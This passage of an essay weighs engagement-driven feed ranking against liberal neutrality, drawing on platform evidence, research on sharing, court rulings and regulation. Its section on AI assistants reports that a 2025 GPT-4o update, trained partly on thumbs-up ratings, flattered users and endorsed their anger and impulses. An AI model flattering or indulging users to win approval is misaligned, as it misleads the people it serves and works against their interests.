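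Their first conclusion favours the defender. Ranking by engagement helps to keep users over the long term, and Stray thinks that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Facebook's internal evidence agrees. One employee wrote, in a document that Gizmodo published, that use drops at once wherever the company turns ranking off, although he or she also thought that ranking lowered the quality of the experience. (Gizmodo has been releasing the leaked collection in batches. It runs to more than 1,300 documents, by the count of Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.)

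The group also concluded that engagement often conflicts with quality, meaning a judgment about an item that doesn't depend on who is looking at it, such as whether it is clickbait or misinformation. Low-quality items usually drew more engagement, though there were exceptions. Yet putting more weight on quality tended to improve retention. In 2019 Facebook tested a feed without its quality terms, such as predictions that a post was clickbait, and the people who got it ended up using Facebook less. Iyer says that the advantage of keeping those terms took about two years to appear, and that keeping them looks like a disadvantage until then. YouTube reports a similar effect over a shorter period. After it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

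A company would drop the quality terms if it judged each change by a two-week experiment but keep them if it waited two years, even if it cared no more about its users in the second case. This supports the defence of long-run measures that the monthly count of Tomas's minutes suggested. It also weakens premise 2, because the most divisive feed is apparently not the one that keeps people longest.

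Stray says that no firm has followed engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Platforms also use paid raters, surveys that ask whether a post was worth seeing, and small buttons for dismissing a post. Facebook has removed some engagement terms for political posts, and two other platforms told the workshop that they do the same. But Iyer says that engagement terms still dominate, as they always have.

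YouTube and Facebook each let a headline number fall in order to raise another form of engagement. YouTube gave up views and gained watch time, while Facebook said it would give up time spent in the hope of more comments and daily visitors. Their surveys and quality ratings go beyond engagement, since the answers aren't behaviour toward content. Even so, Stray and Iyer recommend quality terms to companies largely because these terms improve retention. It is hard to find a documented case in which a company knowingly accepted a lasting loss of users to give users what they said they wanted, though such cases may exist and have gone unpublished.

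According to Stray, only 1 or 2 percent of users use feed controls. The rest may be content with the default, or the controls may be hard to find and have little effect. Either way, the company's choice of default governs nearly everyone's feed.

### What people share and what they seek out

Researchers outside the companies have mostly had to study users' public behaviour. William Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* covers 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, in which each additional word referring to the other political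 side was associated with a 67 percent increase in the odds of the post being shared.

The best-known evidence on novelty comes from Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had assessed and found that people were 70 percent more likely to retweet the false ones. The false stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew replies that expressed more surprise. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed automated accounts. Much of the data predates 2016, when Twitter began ranking its main feed, so ranking is not needed to explain the pattern. Because people pass on surprising things, a system trained on what they share might well learn to favour surprise, but the study did not test that.

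Observation like this can't separate the effect of a post's wording from other influences on sharing. Angry words cluster in posts about angry events, by authors with combative followers. *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), by Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn, found that the link between moral-emotional words and retweets did not hold in all the sets of tweets examined. It also showed that the same kind of analysis could make the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet look like a cause of sharing. On a ranked feed, a count of shares also mixes users' taste with the company's prediction of it, because the software gives more viewers to posts that it expects people to share.

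Audits of YouTube suggest that its recommender plays a smaller role in leading people to extremist channels than critics expected. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived from links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe to them.

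In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real users. One account then kept copying what the user had actually watched, while others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the user had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most partisan users. After about 30 videos, the suggestions beside the player had largely stopped reflecting the user's politics.

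These are good reasons to doubt that YouTube's recommender leads ordinary viewers to extremism, but weaker evidence that users' choices are independent of the recommender. Both audits cover years after the 2019 demotions, so their results may reflect that fix. As with the accounts people follow on X, earlier recommendations may also have shaped the subscriptions and viewing histories that the audits treat as users' own choices. Most importantly for the critic's argument, both audits measured political effects, and a recommender could move everyone gently toward the political centre while still keeping Tomas on the sofa.

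### AI assistants

The makers of assistants such as ChatGPT, which write answers instead of ranking posts, also have to choose what counts as success. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company withdrew it within days. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that held flattery in check. Small-scale tests had shown that users liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

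A thumbs-up is more deliberate than lingering on a video, but it still misled the company. People approve of being agreed with, and may still approve after thinking it over, so asking users' opinions does not by itself protect them from a bad objective.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, when announcing a test of advertising in ChatGPT, it promised not to optimize for time spent. Return visits can still be a measure of success under that promise, and they don't distinguish users who come back because the assistant agrees with them from users who come back because it helps them.

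## What liberals may do about a default that is not neutral

Even if the critic is right that the ordinary engagement feed breaches neutrality, that breach does not by itself free a designer to disregard neutrality in order to promote serious journalism or get people to bed on time. Similarly, a town that has spent too much on lacrosse owes something to residents who prefer other pastimes, but this doesn't entitle it to spend too much on opera.

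### What a breach permits

Because the default feed is not neutral, liberals cannot object that a feed designed to improve users' lives disturbs a neutral starting point. It replaces one ranking that favors a particular view of the good life with another. Liberals can still object, but they have to show that the new ranking is worse than the old one, or that some other ranking is fairer than both.

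Denying premise 4 doesn't justify the default either. If platforms owe users neutrality, both the commercial feed and the improving feed breach it. If they are free to take sides, as a motoring magazine is, they may favour serious journalism as freely as watch time. In either case, neutrality gives no reason to prefer the commercial feed. The state, however, owes neutrality whatever companies do. A company's breach may give the state a reason to correct the unfairness, but it doesn't entitle officials to promote the pastimes they admire.

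A correction can look like perfectionism to someone who doesn't know what it corrects. In Patten's example, one group pays tax at 15 percent and another at 25 percent. A ten-point rebate for the second group restores equal treatment, though someone who knew only about the rebate would call it favouritism. A twenty-point rebate would be favouritism, because that group would then pay only 5 percent. Similarly, an app that makes it easy for Tomas to stop after twenty minutes may only be undoing the company's efforts to keep him. But feeds have no tax rates to compare, so a designer who claims to be correcting a bias can't easily say when the correction is complete.

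Nobody can fairly demand a neutral design if, as Narayanan concludes, none is possible, but some designs are still less partial than others. A feed that offers both "stop here" and "keep going" treats Tomas and Ines more evenly than one that can only keep going, even though somebody still has to order the videos. As long as a company can make changes like that, neutrality is a reason to make them. Perfectionists have more room when the remaining designs are about equally unfair to somebody, because the choice between them then has to rest on another reason. That reason could be that one design encourages a better life, if the designer is right about what is better.

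### Letting users set the weights

A liberal who wants to keep neutrality could let users decide what the feed rewards. Milli's team asked people which tweets they wanted more of, and the resulting feed was calmer but more one-sided. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* bases its method on a broader question, which values people want to see more or less of.

It uses the 19 values on Schwartz's list. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user moves a slider to give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software adds up the products:

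score of a post = sum over all values of (user's weight on the value × strength of the value in the post).

A user might set the weight for tradition to 1, caring to 0.5 and novelty to −0.5. A post about a grandmother's bread that rates 5 for tradition and 3 for caring then scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. A neighbour's appeal for a sick child that rates 6 for caring scores 3. The launch of a new phone that rates 6 for novelty scores −3 and ranks last. An ordinary feed uses the same kind of weighted sum, but here the user sets the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses instead of what she will probably do with it.

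The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In one experiment, 141 American users of X compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. In another, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for those who moved more than one.

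So people can notice the sliders' effect, at least when they use only a few. Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the result, and each lasted a single session. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06), which the researchers take as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the posts by length would probably also produce an order with little correlation to X's. The settings themselves are better evidence. They had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's answers to the questionnaire, so people weren't moving the sliders at random.

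Someone still has to decide which values go on the menu and what to call them. The researchers reworded several of Schwartz's terms to make them easier to understand, changing his group "Self-Enhancement" to "Personal Growth" and "Conservation" to "Stability". The values under "Personal Growth" are achievement, power, wealth and reputation. A user who would never have asked for more posts about power and wealth might ask for more personal growth. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a similar tool with a menu of 78 values from the research literature, and concluded from two user studies that people's needs are too varied for a small menu. A longer menu leaves out fewer people, but some participants found even 19 sliders overwhelming.

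The menu also doesn't help Tomas. He can ask for more posts about responsibility, but no setting of its 19 sliders ends his session.

The default is a bigger problem than the choice of sliders. The software keeps tied posts in X's original order. A user who leaves every slider at zero gives every post a score of zero, so she gets X's engagement ranking unchanged. Even a user who moves the sliders only rearranges posts that X's algorithm has already picked for her. If only 1 or 2 percent of people use feed controls, as Stray says, a platform could adopt this system without changing what nearly everyone sees.

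A company could instead ask every new user to choose, with no answer preselected, and include a question about how long they usually want to stay. The wording would influence some answers, but Patten's test requires only that a menu accommodate rival plans on fair terms, and offering "stop after twenty minutes" next to "keep playing" comes fairly close. However, a company that earns money from viewing has good reason to hide the first option three screens deep. A state could require both options to be equally easy to find, and could defend the rule without taking a position on how people should spend their time.

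### Time spent as evidence in court

A company that wants to keep engagement as the default can argue that users have already chosen it. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted something like this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in November 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, claimed that Meta held a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends. Since Facebook and Instagram are free, the agency couldn't point to a price rise. It argued instead that Meta had made the apps worse, which has the same effect on users as charging more.

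Boasberg used time spent to measure each app's share of the market, not to define quality. Even for market share he called it "an imperfect yardstick", because watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph. His main evidence that the apps had improved was the features Meta had added and the billions it had spent on research. But when users' words and behaviour conflicted, he went by their behaviour.

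In surveys, users said they wanted more posts from friends. Meta had shown some people 20 percent more of these posts and others 20 percent fewer, and time on Facebook hardly changed in either group. It had also withheld Reels, its short videos from strangers, from a control group on Instagram, and people who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than those who didn't. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

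The test with friends' posts supports that conclusion only if time is a good measure of what people value. The Reels test is better evidence because it measured more than time. People with Reels also opened Instagram over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to give it up. In Kleinberg's model, the deliberate part of the mind decides whether to open the app, so a feature that merely made people overstay wouldn't bring them back more often. Still, time rose by 50 percent, so the average visit grew by roughly a third, and we can't tell from the test whether people wanted the longer visits. Habit could also explain some of the extra openings.

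Boasberg also gave little weight to surveys showing that users' opinion of the apps had fallen. Meta's head of survey research had testified that the answers mostly reflect news coverage, and scores did rise when Zuckerberg said he would give away much of his wealth. That is a fair reason to distrust questions about a brand, but it doesn't apply to asking users whether last night's session was worth their time.

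An antitrust court mainly needs to know whether users would switch to other apps, and their behaviour is good evidence of that. The ruling therefore doesn't make engagement a general legal standard for what is good for people, though the remark about giving customers what they want goes further than necessary for a finding about competition.

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal the ruling (Bloomberg, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). According to the summaries in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the agency argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, rather than at trial, and more than two dozen state attorneys general support the appeal. Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization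 case*, 2026). In November, Perlman reported that the court would hear the case in January 2027 (*DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). The FTC could win on timing without disturbing Boasberg's reading of the Reels test, since appeals judges would probably overturn factual findings only for clear error, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) points out.

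### Harm without a theory of flourishing

In response to the ruling, the American columnist Ezra Klein argued in *To beat the algorithm, you need to start paying attention* (December 2025) that competition law is the wrong tool. He thinks competition has made Meta's apps better at holding him and worse for human flourishing, and by analogy he doubts that anyone needs vapes that are harder to put down. He also disputes Boasberg's statement that Meta shows people what they most want to see, saying the company could ask them if it wanted to know.

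Klein argues that the companies exploit the gap between people's attentional instincts and their aspirations. Liberals have trouble objecting because they believe that adults should pursue happiness in their own way as long as they don't harm others. He concludes that society can't "remain neutral on what it means to live our digital lives well", because nobody can judge whether flourishing is being helped or harmed without some view of what it is. Taken literally, this is true of anything that can flourish, including a garden. The more important claim is that regulators need such a view to do their job.

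Liberal Currents' *Ezra Klein, Self-Harm, and Liberal Perfectionism* rejects that claim. Nearly all liberals apart from libertarians accept laws that make adults wear seatbelts and motorcycle helmets. To pass such laws, legislators need some standard of what is bad for people, but they don't need a standard of flourishing. A government that tries to prevent road deaths doesn't take sides between followers of Thomas Aquinas and people who live for pleasure.

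This is a good answer for injuries, but an evening of unwanted videos is harder to classify. Almost every conception of the good counts death in a car crash as a loss, while Tomas's thirty extra minutes are a loss because he had planned to be in bed. The state could treat them as a harm by his own standard without judging whether boats are better than videos. Much of Klein's complaint is of this kind. The aspirations that he says companies exploit belong to the users, so he doesn't need a theory of flourishing to defend them.

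He needs one, or something like it, for people who have no such aspirations. Ines enjoys her ninety minutes. If she kept spending every evening that way after her leg healed, without harming anyone else, only a view about better and worse lives could make it a public concern. Children are a harder case because many haven't yet formed plans that a feed could frustrate. Klein asks whether teenagers should have what they will want from AI companions. Any answer, like any school timetable, depends partly on what adults think children should grow up able to do.

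Even for adults, a limit based on harm can require the comparison that neutral liberals want to avoid. Fastening a seatbelt takes a driver a few seconds, whatever she thinks makes life worth living. By contrast, a law that ended every session at twenty minutes would raise the worth of Tomas's evening from −10 to 20 but cut Ines's from 90 to 20. To decide whether his gain of 30 justifies her loss of 70, legislators would have to weigh one way of spending an evening against another. Letting each user choose a limit avoids this, so for adults the harm approach works best when it gives users control.

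Enforcement also has drawbacks. Klein supports keeping children away from digital temptations and mentions the Kids Off Social Media Act, a bill that would ban accounts for children under 13 and algorithmic recommendations for those under 17. Liberal Currents objects that such rules would require near-constant monitoring of young people, and that Klein points to no well-documented pattern of harm to justify it. It does not object to his other proposal, that companies take on more liability for what goes wrong.

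European law already treats engagement design partly as a question of harm. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that include serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, partly over designs it suspected of encouraging addictive behaviour. Another case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that let users earn points towards rewards through tasks such as watching and liking videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the scheme from the European Union, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August 2024. The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a ranking that doesn't rely on a profile of the user, though they may keep the profiled ranking as the default.

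American families and school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, alleging mainly that the companies were negligent in designing products that hook young people and in failing to warn them. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled on the disputed features one at a time. She held that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability as publishers of other people's posts, barred claims over endless feeds and engagement-driven recommendations. She allowed claims that the companies had failed to provide parental controls or tools for users to limit their own time. If Tomas were fifteen, he could have sued under that ruling over the app's lack of a timer but not over its ranking, even though the ranking was the reason he needed a timer.

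### Preferring some ways of living openly

Some liberals would drop the search for a neutral justification and say, as perfectionists do, that certain uses of attention are better than others. According to Liberal Currents, every liberal between about 1776 and 1950 was a perfectionist of some sort, and American law still contains perfectionist provisions that few people object to. For example, a 1938 statute exempts purchases by non-profit institutions from part of the law against charging different customers different prices, presumably because legislators thought non-commercial work was especially valuable.

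Joseph Raz gave the best-known modern defence in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that choosing one's own life is valuable when the options are good, so governments should support good options, generally without forcing anyone to take them. A city could, for example, pay for an app that recommends local theatre and evening classes, without restricting TikTok. Jonathan Quong replied in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that such subsidies treat adults as people who would not choose well with their own money. This objection still holds for Ines, who doesn't need protection from motor racing, but it is somewhat weaker for Tomas at minute 35, when a company's software is already exploiting a lapse in his judgment.

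Perfectionists sometimes add that neutrality has left people without purpose. Yglesias (2026), in *Liberalism and the search for meaning*, connects Klein's column with that complaint, which he calls "mostly bogus". He may be right, but perfectionists can recommend something better than endless scrolling without blaming liberalism for it.

Putting the recommendation into practice is harder. In 2018 Facebook tried to promote conversation over passive viewing and ended up rewarding arguments. A company or government that knows what is worthwhile still has to find a way to measure it, and people who want attention will write posts to suit the measure.

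Laws with perfectionist names may also do something other than what the names suggest. One of the bills Klein considers promising, the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, would place a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion. Although the title favors one pastime over another, a company with $10 billion in such revenue would owe $3.75 billion whether its users watched lectures or street fights, and whether it ranked posts by engagement or by date. The tax would make advertising less profitable, but it would give the company no reason to stop keeping users like Tomas up at night. A legislator could defend it simply as a way to raise money.

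### Pluralism without neutrality

Lazar thinks platform designers can hardly avoid value judgments, so he gives up neutrality. He doesn't want platforms to promote a single ideal, though, and recommends a liberal pluralism instead. A company that took this advice might admit that its ranking favours some things, explain why, and still leave room for people who live very differently.

Pluralists have difficulty deciding whose ways of life the company must accommodate. If it must accommodate all reasonable ways of life on fair terms, pluralism looks much like Patten's neutrality of treatment. If it must accommodate only worthwhile ones, someone has to decide which those are, and the company returns to perfectionism, though in a version that endorses more ways of life.

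Pluralism is more distinctive when it divides the power to rank posts among many people. Bluesky, a social network, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed, and Mastodon consists of separate servers with their own rules. One designer can make a feed for people who like long essays and another for people who like to argue. Neither designer has to be neutral, just as magazine editors don't, because a user who dislikes one feed can switch to the other and keep the same friends. Being able to switch also answers much of the complaint that users of a large network have nowhere else to go.

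Letting anyone on a network design a feed doesn't settle what a newcomer sees before choosing one, and it will also attract designers who want to keep people scrolling. Writers will probably keep tailoring their posts to whichever feed has the most readers. Still, a biased feed does less damage when its users can replace it without leaving the network, so open feed design seems a better use of Lazar's idea than asking one company to be pluralist on everybody's behalf.

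### Free speech and the power to rank

Any law about ranking faces the objection that it regulates speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* left open how far that objection holds when a company's algorithms, in Kagan's words, "respond solely to how users act online".

The objection is more or less serious depending on what the law requires. A rule that apps must offer a timer or a feed in date order dictates no message, and it lets the company rank posts as it likes for everyone who doesn't use these options. A ban on algorithmic recommendations for people under 17 goes further, because it restricts the company and also denies willing readers a way to find posts. A law that made platforms promote serious journalism would be the hardest to defend, because officials would have to decide what counts as serious and companies would have to spread that judgment.

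Liberals outside America can share this worry without accepting American doctrine. A government that can adjust a feed's weights to help people sleep can also adjust them to hide news of a scandal, and few users would notice that a weight had changed. This is a reason to prefer laws that give users choices over laws that set the ranking, even if the officials who set it have good judgment.

Perfectionists can avoid much of the danger by paying for alternatives instead of controlling existing feeds. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let Congress require officials to consider decency as well as artistic merit when awarding grants, though it would not normally let Congress ban art for being indecent. By similar reasoning, a public broadcaster could run a feed that openly favours concerts and documentaries. Its staff would still judge what is worth watching,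 but Ines could ignore their choices and go back to the racing.
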